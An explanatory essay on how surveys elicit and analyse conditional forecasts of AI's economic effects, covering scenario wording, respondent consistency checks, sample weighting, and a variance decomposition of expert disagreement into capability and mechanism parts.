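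Suppose a bookkeeper earns $200 a day. The first rule allows AI to cost up to $200 for a day's work, and the second allows up to $1,000. The looser limit is better for noticing when an ability first appears, but the stricter one is better for a growth forecast, since few firms would pay $1,000 for $200 of work. Even the stricter rule sets only an upper limit, so it covers both AI that does the day's work for $200 and AI that does it for 20 cents, though the two would have very different effects on the economy. A scenario could avoid this ambiguity by giving a price.

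Reliability also needs a number, because small failure rates add up in long jobs. If a job has ten steps and AI has an 80 percent chance of completing each one, it finishes the whole job only 11 percent of the time (0.8^10). At 99 percent per step, it finishes 90 percent of the time. These figures assume that failures are independent and nobody corrects them. The phrase "as reliable as a professional" covers many kinds of work, but respondents have to decide what it means for each.

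### How many scenarios

Three scenarios cannot describe every possible future, so respondents had to judge which would be the *best match*. The slow scenario therefore also covers a future in which AI stops improving, and the rapid one covers AI far more capable than anything the scenarios describe. This assigns every future to a scenario, as the weighted average requires, but it makes the slow and rapid scenarios each cover a very wide range of futures.

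LEAP used the same three scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Yarrow Bouchard, 2025) called even the slow scenario extremely aggressive and argued that the lowest option should describe little or no progress. A member of the survey team replied that some respondents thought AI had already achieved the slow scenario. Those respondents would be answering a different question from Bouchard when they made forecasts for that scenario, because they would take it to mean five years of no further progress and Bouchard would take it to mean remarkable progress.

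The team member also defended using few scenarios, saying that more would burden respondents and make their answers worse. This is a serious constraint, since the economic survey took eight hours on average and a fourth scenario would have added at least two more numbers for every outcome, one for each date. The OECD uses four scenarios, including one in which progress stalls. Including a stall scenario seems worth the extra effort if respondents disagree about whether progress will continue at all.

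More scenarios would narrow the band of capabilities each one covers but not remove it. Karger and colleagues note that one person might imagine AI that only just qualifies as rapid, while another imagines AI well past that point. A growth forecast doesn't show which they had in mind. Researchers can find out by asking respondents what result they would expect on a particular AI test in each scenario. If their answers for "rapid" are far apart, the band is too wide, and some of what looks like disagreement about mechanisms is about capability.

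### Who decides which scenario came true

No official statistic will show whether AI progress by 2030 was moderate or rapid. Karger and colleagues therefore asked respondents to imagine a panel of AI experts, economists and policy experts at the end of 2030, and to give the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. The forecasts can then be scored later. But a respondent's forecast of the panel's choice is different from their own belief about AI.

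A blogger worked through the difference in titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025). Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance. The expert thinks the panel would choose "rapid" 90 percent of the time if progress really was rapid, and 20 percent of the time if it was not. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then:

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36, or 36 percent

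If this expert expects 12 percent growth with rapid progress and 2 percent without it, their unconditional forecast should be 4.3 percent. Using the panel's 36 percent probability of rapid progress instead would make it 5.6 percent.

LEAP's own question was even harder to interpret because respondents had to estimate what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario. Someone certain that 30 percent would choose "slow" and someone who thought that figure only slightly more likely than not would both answer 30 percent. The institute first reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios, then corrected its wording after Bouchard and titotal objected. Ezra Karger defended asking about the panel, arguing that even a stubborn expert can usefully forecast what colleagues will say and that researchers can reward accurate forecasts.

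Both purposes are reasonable, so the best solution is probably titotal's suggestion to ask experts for their own probability and, separately, for a forecast of the panel's choice. A fixed test could replace the panel and leave less room for argument, but Sarma and colleagues point out that AI systems often reach the top of leading tests within two years of the tests' release. A test chosen in 2025 might not distinguish moderate from rapid progress by 2030.

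Karger and colleagues avoided the percentage question, but they showed respondents LEAP's average answers before asking for their own. This may have made the answers more alike, although the economists still gave rapid progress a much lower probability than the average they saw.

### The Threshold 2030 conference

An earlier project shows what happens when scenarios and forecasts are not connected. Threshold 2030 was a conference in Boston on October 30 and 31, 2024. Convergence Analysis, a research group, and Metaculus invited 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters, including people from OpenAI, the OECD and the United Nations. They considered three scenarios for 2030:

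1. AI systems are better versions of the language models of 2024 and still depend on human direction.
2. AI outperforms people on 95 percent of well-defined tasks but is worse at combining tasks and needs oversight.
3. AI outperforms people at all cognitive work and can step into nearly all human jobs.

These are much shorter than the scenarios of Karger and colleagues, and they vary mainly in how general the AI is. Their brevity makes them easy to remember but leaves readers more to fill in. The third scenario is also ambiguous about physical work. It has AI replacing people in nearly all jobs, but AI could surpass people at all cognitive work and still be unable to lift a patient or lay bricks.

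On the first day, participants described the economy and society they would expect in each scenario. Their accounts ranged from modest unemployment in the first scenario to 40 percent unemployment in the third. On the second day, five groups drew diagrams of how AI might affect outcomes such as productivity and inequality. A diagram could link the rules for AI in drug testing to the length of clinical trials, and the length of trials to productivity. Participants also debated whether labor's share of income would rise or fall.

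Their numerical forecasts for 2030 were far less dramatic. They expected 6 percent more physicians, 9 percent fewer programmers and a stable share of income for labor. These forecasts need not contradict their stories, because the organisers had asked participants what they themselves expected, without assuming any scenario. Participants might have thought the third scenario unlikely by 2030, or that its effects would take longer to arrive. To distinguish these explanations, the organisers would have needed a probability for each scenario and a forecast of the same quantities within it, both of which Karger and colleagues collected.

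### The scenarios and the AI of late 2026

Scenarios also go out of date. Experts were already answering questions about the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios in June 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported that the best AI score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5 percent in October 2025. By July 2026 the record was 16.1 percent. Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent in November.

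The 41.3 percent score on the index doesn't show that AI is close to the slow scenario, in which it can do about half of all eight-hour freelance software jobs, because the index also covers other kinds of work and longer projects. It consists of 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and audio production as well as web applications, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an account of the July results by the Chinese technology site 新智元. The typical project took a professional 11.5 hours. AI could be excellent at software and still do poorly on the index because it was bad at 3D modelling.

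Tests of software work alone are a closer match. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that AI can complete. Sarma and colleagues cite its estimate that a model tested in December 2025 could complete tasks of nearly five hours 50 percent of the time. In May 2026 a newer model completed tasks of just over three hours 80 percent of the time, and it could presumably complete considerably longer ones 50 percent of the time. AI has very probably passed the slow scenario's software benchmark four years early, although METR's tasks are not freelance jobs. In April and May 2026, the median LEAP expert expected the 80 percent figure to reach only 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

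Progress in robotics is harder to match to a scenario. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test, while the other models with scores in Anthropic's comparison got 28 to 39 percent. Success in a simulation does not show that a robot can unload a dishwasher in someone's kitchen. In December 2025, Bouchard noted that Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032, and argued that even the slow scenario assumed too much.

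The AI of late 2026 may be ahead of the slow scenario in software and behind it in housework. An economist who is asked today to suppose slow progress by 2030 must either imagine that AI gets worse at programming or ignore what the scenario says about it. Economists will choose differently, and the survey won't record which choice each one made. If respondents say that parts of a scenario have already happened, that is the clearest sign that it needs rewriting.

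The Forecasting Research Institute nevertheless kept the slow and rapid scenarios for the LEAP rounds that ran between May and July 2026, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026). Keeping the text helps because new wording would make it hard to tell whether experts had changed their minds or were answering a different question. A survey could use the old and new texts side by side for one round to measure how much the wording matters.

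Asking respondents what they think AI can already do would also help, because two economists who disagree about today's AI will probably read even a carefully written description of future progress differently. Karger and colleagues included a short quiz on existing capabilities, with questions such as how long a software task AI could complete as of August 2025.

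## Asking for conditional forecasts and checking that they fit together

Once the scenarios exist, researchers can ask people how probable each one is and what would happen to the economy in it. Karger and colleagues asked the same people both questions, which lets researchers check whether each person's answers are consistent. Other researchers could copy most of their procedure, though parts of it need improvement.

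### The people who answered

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 of them finished it. The researchers kept 121 after removing people who did not meet the criteria for their group, such as economists without enough relevant work. They also recruited superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and members of the American public.

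| Group | Where the researchers found them | Final number | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | Papers on AI, growth or technology; conferences; leading departments; lists of well-known economists | 69 | $100 an hour |
| AI experts | AI companies (27 people) and US think tanks (25 people) | 52 | $100 an hour |
| Superforecasters | Earlier forecasting projects | 38 | $60 an hour |
| General public | An online survey platform | 401 | $30 in total, later $40 |

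The experts and superforecasters could claim between five and ten hours' pay, and the survey took eight hours on average. The researchers also offered prizes for the most insightful written explanations, including ten $500 prizes for the experts. They could not pay for accuracy in the same way, because nobody will know until 2030 or 2050 how accurate the main forecasts were.

### The questions

The questionnaire opens with multiple-choice questions about AI's effects on society by 2050. Respondents then read the three scenarios, give each a probability and take the quiz on what AI can already do. Next they make some short-term forecasts, such as inflation in March 2026, and answer the main economic questions. The last questions are about policy.

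Respondents forecast each economic outcome unconditionally and then under each scenario. They did this for 2030 and 2050, with growth averaged over the five years before each date.

A single number would not show how unsure a person was, so the survey asked for three percentiles for each of five outcomes, including growth and labor force participation. A respondent thinks the result is equally likely to land above or below their 50th percentile, or median. They give a 10 percent chance to a result below their 10th percentile and a 10 percent chance to one above their 90th. Respondents gave all three for the unconditional forecast and the rapid scenario, but only the median for the slow and moderate scenarios. That made eight numbers for growth at each date, or sixteen across the two dates. Asking only for medians in two scenarios kept an already long survey from getting longer, but the survey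 therefore did not record how unsure people were about growth under slow or moderate progress.

The order of the questions may have influenced the answers. Someone who has just written 2.5 percent as their overall forecast might choose conditional forecasts close to it, without considering each scenario separately. A future survey could ask half its respondents for the conditional forecasts first and compare the two groups' answers.

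### What the groups expect

On average, the economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6 percent, moderate progress 47.4 percent and rapid progress 14.0 percent. A quarter of them gave rapid progress 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more.

The group averages are much closer together. Karger and colleagues report that economists put the combined probability of moderate and rapid progress at 61 percent, and AI experts put it at 62 percent. For rapid progress alone, superforecasters gave the lowest probability, 12.6 percent, and the general public gave the highest, 18.1 percent.

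The table below lists each group's median forecast for yearly growth, in percent.

| Group and date | Unconditional | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, 2030 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| AI experts, 2030 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Superforecasters, 2030 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| General public, 2030 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Economists, 2050 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
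| AI experts, 2050 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters, 2050 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| General public, 2050 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The unconditional forecasts for 2030 are almost identical, so asking only for those would have suggested near-total agreement. The differences appear in the rapid scenario, especially for 2050, when the median AI expert expects growth 1.8 percentage points faster than the median economist does. Even the AI experts' forecasts are far below the 30 percent growth in Epoch AI's model. The median of their 90th-percentile forecasts for 2050 in the rapid scenario is 9.3 percent.

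Growth of 3.5 percent compounds into a much larger economy over time. Karger and colleagues calculate that the US economy would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050 under the economists' rapid scenario, 25 percent more than the $43.7 trillion under the economists' unconditional forecast.

The economists Moll and Imas (2026) did not rely on the survey and reached a somewhat higher figure. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, they write that AI capabilities are already exploding, but they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. Like Cowen and Karpathy, they expect very capable AI without explosive growth, so their disagreement with the people who forecast 30 percent is mostly about mechanisms.

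The groups also forecast labor force participation and the share of wealth that the richest 10 percent of households will own. Participation was 62.6 percent in early 2025, and the wealth share was 71.2 percent in 2023. These are the medians for 2050, in percent:

| Group | Participation, unconditional | Participation, rapid | Wealth share, unconditional | Wealth share, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
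| Economists | 58.3 | 55.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| AI experts | 60.0 | 54.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| Superforecasters | 58.2 | 54.6 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| General public | 60.0 | 57.7 | 75.0 | 80.0 |

Economists and AI experts differ sharply over growth in the rapid scenario, but their median forecasts for participation are only a point apart and their median forecasts for wealth are the same. Superforecasters are close to the economists on growth and participation but expect rapid progress to barely change the distribution of wealth. Asking only about growth would therefore give a misleading picture of which groups disagree.

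Under rapid progress, the median economist expects the typical household to earn $100,000 a year in 2050, after adjusting for inflation, up from $80,610 in 2023. The median AI expert expects only $95,000, despite forecasting much faster economic growth. The AI experts also expect workers to receive a smaller share of output (40 percent, against the economists' 45 percent) and unemployment to be higher (8 percent, against 6 percent). They apparently think AI would make the economy richer than economists expect, but that ordinary households would get a smaller share of the gain.

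### Checking the arithmetic

If the economists' answers are coherent, weighting their conditional forecasts by the scenario probabilities should give roughly their unconditional forecast. For growth to 2030, the calculation is:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47

The economists' unconditional median was 2.5 percent, so the forecasts fit together. The same calculation works for most of the other outcomes, but not for the share of work hours in which people use generative AI.

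| Economists' median forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth, 2050 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Labor's share of output, 2050 | 52% | 50% | 45% | 50.1% | 50% |
| Work hours with generative AI, 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 12.6% | 10.1% |

The gap in the last row isn't necessarily a mistake, because medians don't have to satisfy the formula. For work hours, the rapid-progress forecast is much further from the moderate-progress forecast than the slow-progress forecast is, so people's averages are probably above their medians.

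A group's median forecasts can also fail the check when every member's forecasts are coherent, as they were for forecasters A, B and C in the invented example. Their probabilities of rapid progress were 50, 10 and 50 percent, which average 37 percent. Their median growth forecast was 12 percent with rapid progress and 2 percent without it, so the group calculation gives 5.7 percent. But their unconditional forecasts were 3, 3 and 7 percent, with a median of 3 percent. The results differ because the calculation combines growth forecasts from some members with probabilities from others.

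A group can also pass the check when its members are inconsistent, if their errors cancel out. And the check is easy to pass when the conditional forecasts are close together. If the economists had doubled the probability of rapid progress to 28 percent and lowered the probability of slow progress by the same amount, the weighted average for 2030 would have risen only from 2.5 to 2.6 percent. Good agreement in the growth figures is therefore weak evidence that the economists thought carefully about how the scenarios fit together.

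### When one person's answers do not fit

A better test is to check each person's forecasts separately. Karger and colleagues did this and contacted experts and superforecasters whose answers looked inconsistent. They explained the problem and invited them to revise their answers, but said they were free to keep them. If someone's unconditional forecast was outside the range of their three conditional forecasts and they did not correct it, the researchers excluded their forecasts for that outcome.

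This rule is a sensible minimum. A person who expects 2, 3 and 4 percent growth in the three scenarios cannot consistently expect 5 percent overall, since the scenarios are meant to cover every possibility. The rule also holds for medians. A person's overall median always lies between their lowest and highest conditional medians, though it need not equal the weighted average of those medians.

The direct comparison with the weighted average was much more lenient, flagging an answer only if the gap was more than five times the unconditional forecast. For someone who forecast 2.5 percent growth, that meant a gap of more than 12.5 percentage points. If forecaster B had answered 5 percent instead of 3, both tests would have accepted the answer. The published forecasts are therefore free of the most obvious contradictions but not necessarily coherent.

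An inconsistency can have several causes, which call for different responses. The person may have typed the wrong number or read "unconditional" as "without AI". Some people give their forecast for the scenario they think most likely as their overall forecast. One superforecaster, for example, wrote that slow progress was also their unconditional scenario, and forecast 2.5 percent growth to 2030 in both, but 5 percent under rapid progress. An unconditional forecast of 2.5 percent may be reasonable as a median, but as an average it ignores the chance of faster growth.

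The probabilities can also cause a failed check, because they are forecasts of what a panel will choose. Someone who expected the panel to be too easily impressed could answer every question honestly and still fail.

Or the person may hold beliefs that really conflict. An economist might think that rapid progress is quite likely and would transform the economy, but give an unconditional forecast of ordinary growth out of professional habit. Pointing out the conflict is useful because the economist's response helps identify its source. If they lower the probability of rapid progress, they were less sure about capability than their first answers suggested. If they raise their unconditional forecast, habit had kept it low.

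A future survey could calculate the weighted average on screen and immediately ask the respondent to explain any large gap. Asking for average growth as well as the median would also help, because the formula would then apply exactly. Neither change would add much time to an eight-hour survey.

Asking people to reconsider their forecasts can make a group look more united than it is. Besides contradictions, the researchers flagged unusual opinions, such as a belief that faster AI progress would push an outcome in the opposite direction from what more than 85 percent of respondents expected. Someone with a good reason for such a view might have abandoned it after getting the email. The revisions and exclusions seem to have had little effect on the results. They lowered the economists' median forecast for growth to 2030 under rapid progress from 3.5 percent to 3.3 percent.

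Members of the public could not revise their answers, and the main growth results include only 261 of the 401, compared with 64 of the 69 economists. The public's medians are therefore more representative of people who managed the arithmetic than of Americans in general.

### Who did not answer

About 3 percent of the experts who received an invitation finished the survey. People who spend a working day forecasting the effects of AI may be more interested in the subject, or more worried about it, than their colleagues. The response from AI companies was especially low. The researchers took up to about 2,200 names from these companies, and 30 people finished.

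Karger and colleagues found that the economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European than the full list of economists they had sampled. Only 26 percent of participants had more than 20 years of experience, compared with 57 percent of the full list, and 35 percent worked in North America, compared with 55 percent. The final sample also had few famous economists, with only two from the group that included Nobel laureates.

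To correct for this, the researchers weighted the economists by experience and continent so that underrepresented groups counted more. In the most extreme case, one economist counted about 13 times as much as another. The weighting noticeably changed some results, lowering the median forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress from 4.0 to 3.5 percent for growth and from 58 to 55 percent for participation. These changes are small compared with the economists' uncertainty, but the 55 percent forecast depends heavily on a few experienced or North American economists.

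Weighting cannot correct for differences that the researchers did not measure, such as enthusiasm for AI. If the senior Americans who answered were unusually interested in AI, giving them more weight would make the problem worse.

In February 2026, members of LEAP, the regular panel of experts, answered a shorter version of the survey. The median LEAP economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice as high as the median economist in the main survey. Yet the LEAP economists forecast similar growth in that scenario, at 3.0 percent for 2030 and 4.0 percent for 2050. This is somewhat reassuring, but the LEAP members are volunteers too, so both groups could share a bias.

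### Historical charts and old probabilities

Respondents entered their forecasts next to a chart of past data. The growth chart showed that the economy had grown about 2.4 percent a year over the previous five years, and every group's median unconditional forecast for 2030 was 2.4 or 2.5 percent. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the charts may have anchored respondents, keeping their forecasts too close to the historical number.

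Past growth is also useful evidence, and a forecaster who ignored it would probably do worse. But an anchor would be a particular problem for a survey of conditional forecasts, because it would pull them all towards the same number. The scenarios would then look too similar, and some of the disagreement about mechanisms would be hidden. Moll and Imas did not have the survey's chart in front of them, and their 4 to 5 percent is above the economists' median but within the economists' range. That suggests the chart does not fully explain the moderate forecasts. A more direct test would show the chart to a random half of the respondents.

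The scenario probabilities have a different weakness, since they go out of date quickly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He found that AI experts had underestimated it, and that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it even more. The economists might well put the probability of rapid progress above 14 percent today.

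Because the survey kept the two kinds of answer apart, a reader can replace the old probabilities and keep the conditional forecasts. If the chances of slow, moderate and rapid progress were 10, 40 and 50 percent, the economists' conditional medians for 2050 would give:

0.10 × 2.0 + 0.40 × 2.8 + 0.50 × 3.5 = 3.1

Growth would be 3.1 percent a year instead of the 2.6 percent forecast under the original probabilities. So even a large change in the economists' views about AI capability would add only half a percentage point to their growth forecast, unless they also changed their views about what capable AI does to the economy. They might, since a year in which AI improved greatly and the economy barely changed would be evidence about that effect.

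Researchers will be able to check only some of the conditional forecasts. If the panel decides in 2030 that progress was moderate, researchers can score the forecasts for moderate progress but will never learn whether those for slow and rapid progress were right. The forecasts for rapid progress matter most for contingency plans, but the economists think it unlikely that anyone will be able to check them.

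### A conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

The difference between the rapid and slow forecasts can reflect more than the effect of AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains conditional questions with an example about American elections, in everyday language that asks about cause and effect: if the Democrats win, "how will that affect the chances of a stock market crash?" A conditional forecast instead estimates how likely a crash is in the cases where the Democrats win. If a weak economy makes both a Democratic win and a crash more likely, crashes will be more common after Democratic wins even if the winner has no influence on the market.

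The same thing can happen with AI. Rapid progress is more likely in a world with heavy investment, cheap energy and peaceful trade, and those conditions would help the economy anyway. Suppose growth is 2 percent without an investment boom or rapid AI progress, and each would add 1 percentage point regardless of the other. The chance of a boom is 50 percent. The chance of rapid progress is 40 percent if there is a boom and 10 percent if there isn't.

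| | Chance of a boom | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress | 80% | 2 + 1 + 0.8 = 3.8% |
| No rapid progress | 40% | 2 + 0.4 = 2.4% |

The conditional forecasts differ by 1.4 points, but AI causes only 1 point of the difference. The other 0.4 points come from the boom, which is twice as likely in scenarios with rapid progress.

Karger and colleagues face this problem in their best-known result, that rapid progress would cost about 10 million jobs by 2050. Their calculation starts from a participation rate of 62 percent in February 2026. The economists' median for 2050 is 55.0 percent under rapid progress, a fall of 7 points, and 59.2 percent under slow progress, a fall of 2.8 points. The researchers treat the slow scenario as a rough guide to what would happen without much displacement by AI, since an aging population would reduce participation anyway. They attribute the remaining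 4.2 points to AI, which is 60 percent of the fall, though they describe it as "roughly half". The adult population they use is about 270 million:

0.042 × 270 million = 11.3 million people

They round this down to 10 million because the calculation is imprecise. They also warn that worlds with rapid progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways, so the figure does not isolate AI's effect.

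The number could be too low or too high. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do half of all one-day freelance software jobs, so it may displace some workers, and subtracting that scenario would leave them out. But some of the 11 million might have left work by choice, either because rapid AI progress had made the country rich enough for people to retire early or because the government had introduced generous benefits.

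"Lost jobs" is also imprecise, because people who lose a job and look for another still count as participating in the labor force. The economists expect unemployment in 2050 to be 6 percent under rapid progress and 5 percent under slow progress. At those rates, 51.7 percent of adults would have jobs under rapid progress and 56.2 percent under slow progress, a gap of about 12 million people.

Conditional forecasts are still the right input for the weighted average, which has to include everything that tends to come with each scenario. Causal estimates would give the wrong total. A finance ministry preparing for rapid progress also needs the full forecast. But researchers can misinterpret differences between people's forecasts. Two economists might agree about what AI does to employment, but one might assume that rapid progress comes with a trade war and the other that it comes with a boom.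 Their forecasts for the rapid scenario would then differ, and the survey would count this as disagreement about AI's economic effects.

The survey's policy questions show how to ask about causes. Respondents estimated how growth and participation would change if the United States adopted measures such as a universal basic income of $1,000 a month. The researchers told them to consider each policy in isolation and disregard the conditions that might lead a government to adopt it. Otherwise, a respondent might have assumed that the country would introduce a basic income only after AI had destroyed many jobs, and forecast low participation for that reason, regardless of the policy's own effect. The median economist estimated that a basic income would lower participation in 2030 by 2 points.

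Researchers could similarly ask respondents to suppose that an unexpected technical discovery turned slow AI progress into rapid progress, while the government, population and trade policy stayed the same. The gap between that forecast and respondents' ordinary forecast for rapid progress would show how much of the ordinary forecast depends on other conditions they expect to accompany rapid progress.

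## Calculating how much each question contributes to the disagreement

Karger and colleagues used their survey to test Cunningham's claim that the disagreement is about AI, not economics. They had each person's scenario probabilities and conditional forecasts, so they could calculate how much each set of answers contributes to the spread of opinion. Their calculation for a whole group has four parts and is easier to follow after a simpler one for two people.

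### Two forecasters

The paper includes an example with two hypothetical forecasters. To keep them apart from A, B and C, call them D and E.

| Forecaster | Probability of rapid progress | Growth with it | Growth without it | Unconditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 40% | 8% | 2% | 4.40% |
| E | 10% | 6% | 2.4% | 2.76% |

D's forecast is 1.64 percentage points higher than E's. As with A and B, how much each belief contributes to the gap depends on which one changes first. If E adopted D's probability first, E's forecast would rise by 1.08 points, and adopting D's growth figures would add the other 0.56. If E adopted D's growth figures first, E's forecast would fall by 0.16 points, and adopting D's probability would then raise it by 1.80.

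A reasonable compromise is to average the results from the two orders. This gives the same answer as changing one belief while holding the other at the two people's average. D thinks rapid progress would add 6 points of growth and E thinks it would add 3.6, so their average is 4.8. Their average probability of rapid progress is 25 percent.

capability: (0.40 − 0.10) × 4.8 = 1.44 points

mechanisms: 0.25 × (8 − 6) + 0.75 × (2 − 2.4) = 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 points

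So 88 percent of the gap comes from capability. The mechanism part is small partly because D expects more growth than E if progress is rapid and less if it isn't, and these differences partly cancel.

For A and B, who both forecast 3 percent, the same rule gives 2.4 points for capability and −2.4 points for mechanisms. These two figures describe their dispute better than the zero gap between their forecasts.

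### A formula for a whole group

Even splitting the gap in all 2,346 pairs of the survey's 69 economists would leave out how unsure each economist is. Karger and colleagues therefore divide up the *variance* of the forecasts, the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is a typical distance from the mean in percentage points.

Imagine picking a forecaster at random, then picking a scenario using that forecaster's probabilities, and finally drawing a growth rate from the range that the forecaster considers possible in that scenario. If you repeated this many times, the growth rates would vary for four reasons:

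- Each forecaster is unsure what growth would be in a given scenario.
- Forecasters expect different growth in the same scenario, which is mechanism disagreement.
- Each forecaster is unsure which scenario will occur.
- Forecasters give the scenarios different probabilities, which is capability disagreement.

To measure these, the researchers use the law of total variance. It states that if you sort results into groups, the total variance equals the average variance inside the groups plus the variance of the group averages. Let Y be the growth rate, R the scenario and I the forecaster, and write E for an average and V for a variance. Sorting by scenario gives:

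V(Y) = E[V(Y | R)] + V(M)

Here M is the pooled mean, the average growth that the group as a whole expects in whichever scenario occurs. Sorting each of these two terms by forecaster then gives the four parts, in the same order as the list above:

V(Y) = E[V(Y | R, I)] + E[V(E(Y | R, I) | R)] + E[V(M | I)] + V(E(M | I))

With only two scenarios, the last two parts become much simpler. If p is a forecaster's probability of rapid progress, then:

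uncertainty about which scenario occurs = average of p × (1 − p), times the squared gap between the pooled means

capability disagreement = variance of p, times the squared gap between the pooled means

D and E make a convenient test. Each one's forecast has a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points with rapid progress and 0.6 points without it. D supplies four fifths of the total probability the two assign to rapid progress, so their pooled mean for that scenario is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6 percent. D supplies two fifths of the probability they assign to no rapid progress, so their pooled mean for that scenario is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24 percent. The gap between the pooled means is 5.36 points.

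| Part | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-forecaster uncertainty inside scenarios | 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² | 0.47 | 7.8% |
| Mechanism disagreement | 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.038 | 0.19 | 3.1% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario occurs | 0.165 × 5.36² | 4.74 | 78% |
| Capability disagreement | 0.0225 × 5.36² | 0.65 | 11% |

In the second row, 0.64 and 0.038 are the variances of the two forecasters' expected growth rates in each scenario. These shares match the ones in the paper. Most of the variance comes from the third part, because D and E both think rapid progress would make an enormous difference and neither knows whether it will happen.

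Without the two kinds of uncertainty, the two remaining parts show what they disagree about. Capability accounts for 77 percent of the total of these two parts, somewhat less than the 88 percent from the two-person rule. In the variance formula, D's higher forecast with rapid progress and lower forecast without it both add to the disagreement instead of canceling out.

For A and B, the two rules differ much more. The two-person rule attributes the disagreement equally to capability and mechanisms, but the variance formula gives 0.44 for capability and 2.67 (86 percent) for mechanisms. B expects rapid progress to add 10 points of growth but gives it only a 10 percent chance, so B has little influence on the pooled mean for that scenario. The gap between the pooled means is therefore small, which makes the capability part small too. So the formula tends to attribute more of the disagreement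 to mechanisms when the people who expect the largest effects think rapid progress is unlikely.

### The results

To apply the formula to real answers, Karger and colleagues fitted a normal distribution (a bell curve) to the three percentiles each economist gave for growth, once for the unconditional forecast and once for the rapid scenario. They had only medians for slow and moderate progress, so they merged these into a single scenario and calculated the forecast for it that each economist's other answers implied. If an economist expects 2.5 percent growth overall and 3.3 percent with rapid progress, and gives rapid progress a 14 percent chance, expected growth in the merged scenario is (2.5 − 0.14 × 3.3) / 0.86 = 2.4 percent.

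The table below gives the percentage of the variance that comes from each part, for growth to 2030 and labor force participation in 2050.

| Group and outcome | Uncertainty inside scenarios | Mechanism disagreement | Uncertainty about which scenario | Capability disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, growth | 78.7 | 16.1 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| AI experts, growth | 79.7 | 14.3 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Superforecasters, growth | 83.1 | 10.8 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
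| General public, growth | 75.5 | 17.5 | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| Economists, participation | 56.7 | 39.7 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| AI experts, participation | 34.0 | 61.7 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Superforecasters, participation | 71.8 | 25.4 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| General public, participation | 57.8 | 40.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

For the economists' growth forecasts, mechanism disagreement is about fifty times as large as capability disagreement. The pattern is the same for median household income, unemployment and the concentration of wealth. Across all four groups, five outcomes and two dates, the capability share is at most 0.8 percent and the mechanism share is at least 7 percent. Karger and colleagues conclude from these figures that experts disagree mainly about mechanisms.

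Variances are squared, so comparing them makes a large ratio look even larger. In percentage points of growth, the economists' disagreement about mechanisms has a standard deviation of about 0.6, roughly seven times the 0.08 for their disagreement about capabilities. Both are smaller than a typical economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario, which is 1.3 points. Most of the spread in the forecasts therefore comes from individual uncertainty rather than disagreement. The exception is the AI experts' forecasts for participation in 2050, where the disagreement between experts is larger than their individual uncertainty.

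Learning which scenario came true would not make the economists much more certain about growth. The standard deviation of their pooled forecasts is now 1.49 points. It would fall to 1.36 if progress were slow or moderate, but rise to 1.98 if progress were rapid.

### Why the capability share is so small

The economists disagree about how fast AI will progress, even though the capability share is only 0.3 percent. A quarter of them give slow progress a probability of 17 percent or less, and another quarter give it 60 percent or more. For rapid progress, the corresponding figures are 7 and 20 percent.

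The share is small because the other number in the formula, the gap between the pooled means, is small. Karger and colleagues do not report this gap, but their figures imply it is only about 1 percentage point. If rapid progress would add 1 point of growth, two economists whose probabilities differ by 13 points will differ by only 0.13 points in their overall forecasts.

There is also an upper limit on how much capability disagreement could contribute. For a given average probability, the variance of people's probabilities is largest when everyone is certain but they disagree. With an average of 14 percent, the extreme case is that 14 percent of the economists are sure that progress will be rapid and the other 86 percent are sure that it will not. All the uncertainty about which scenario will occur would then be capability disagreement, which would still make up only 5.1 percent of the variance.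 Mechanism disagreement, at 16.1 percent, would remain about three times as large.

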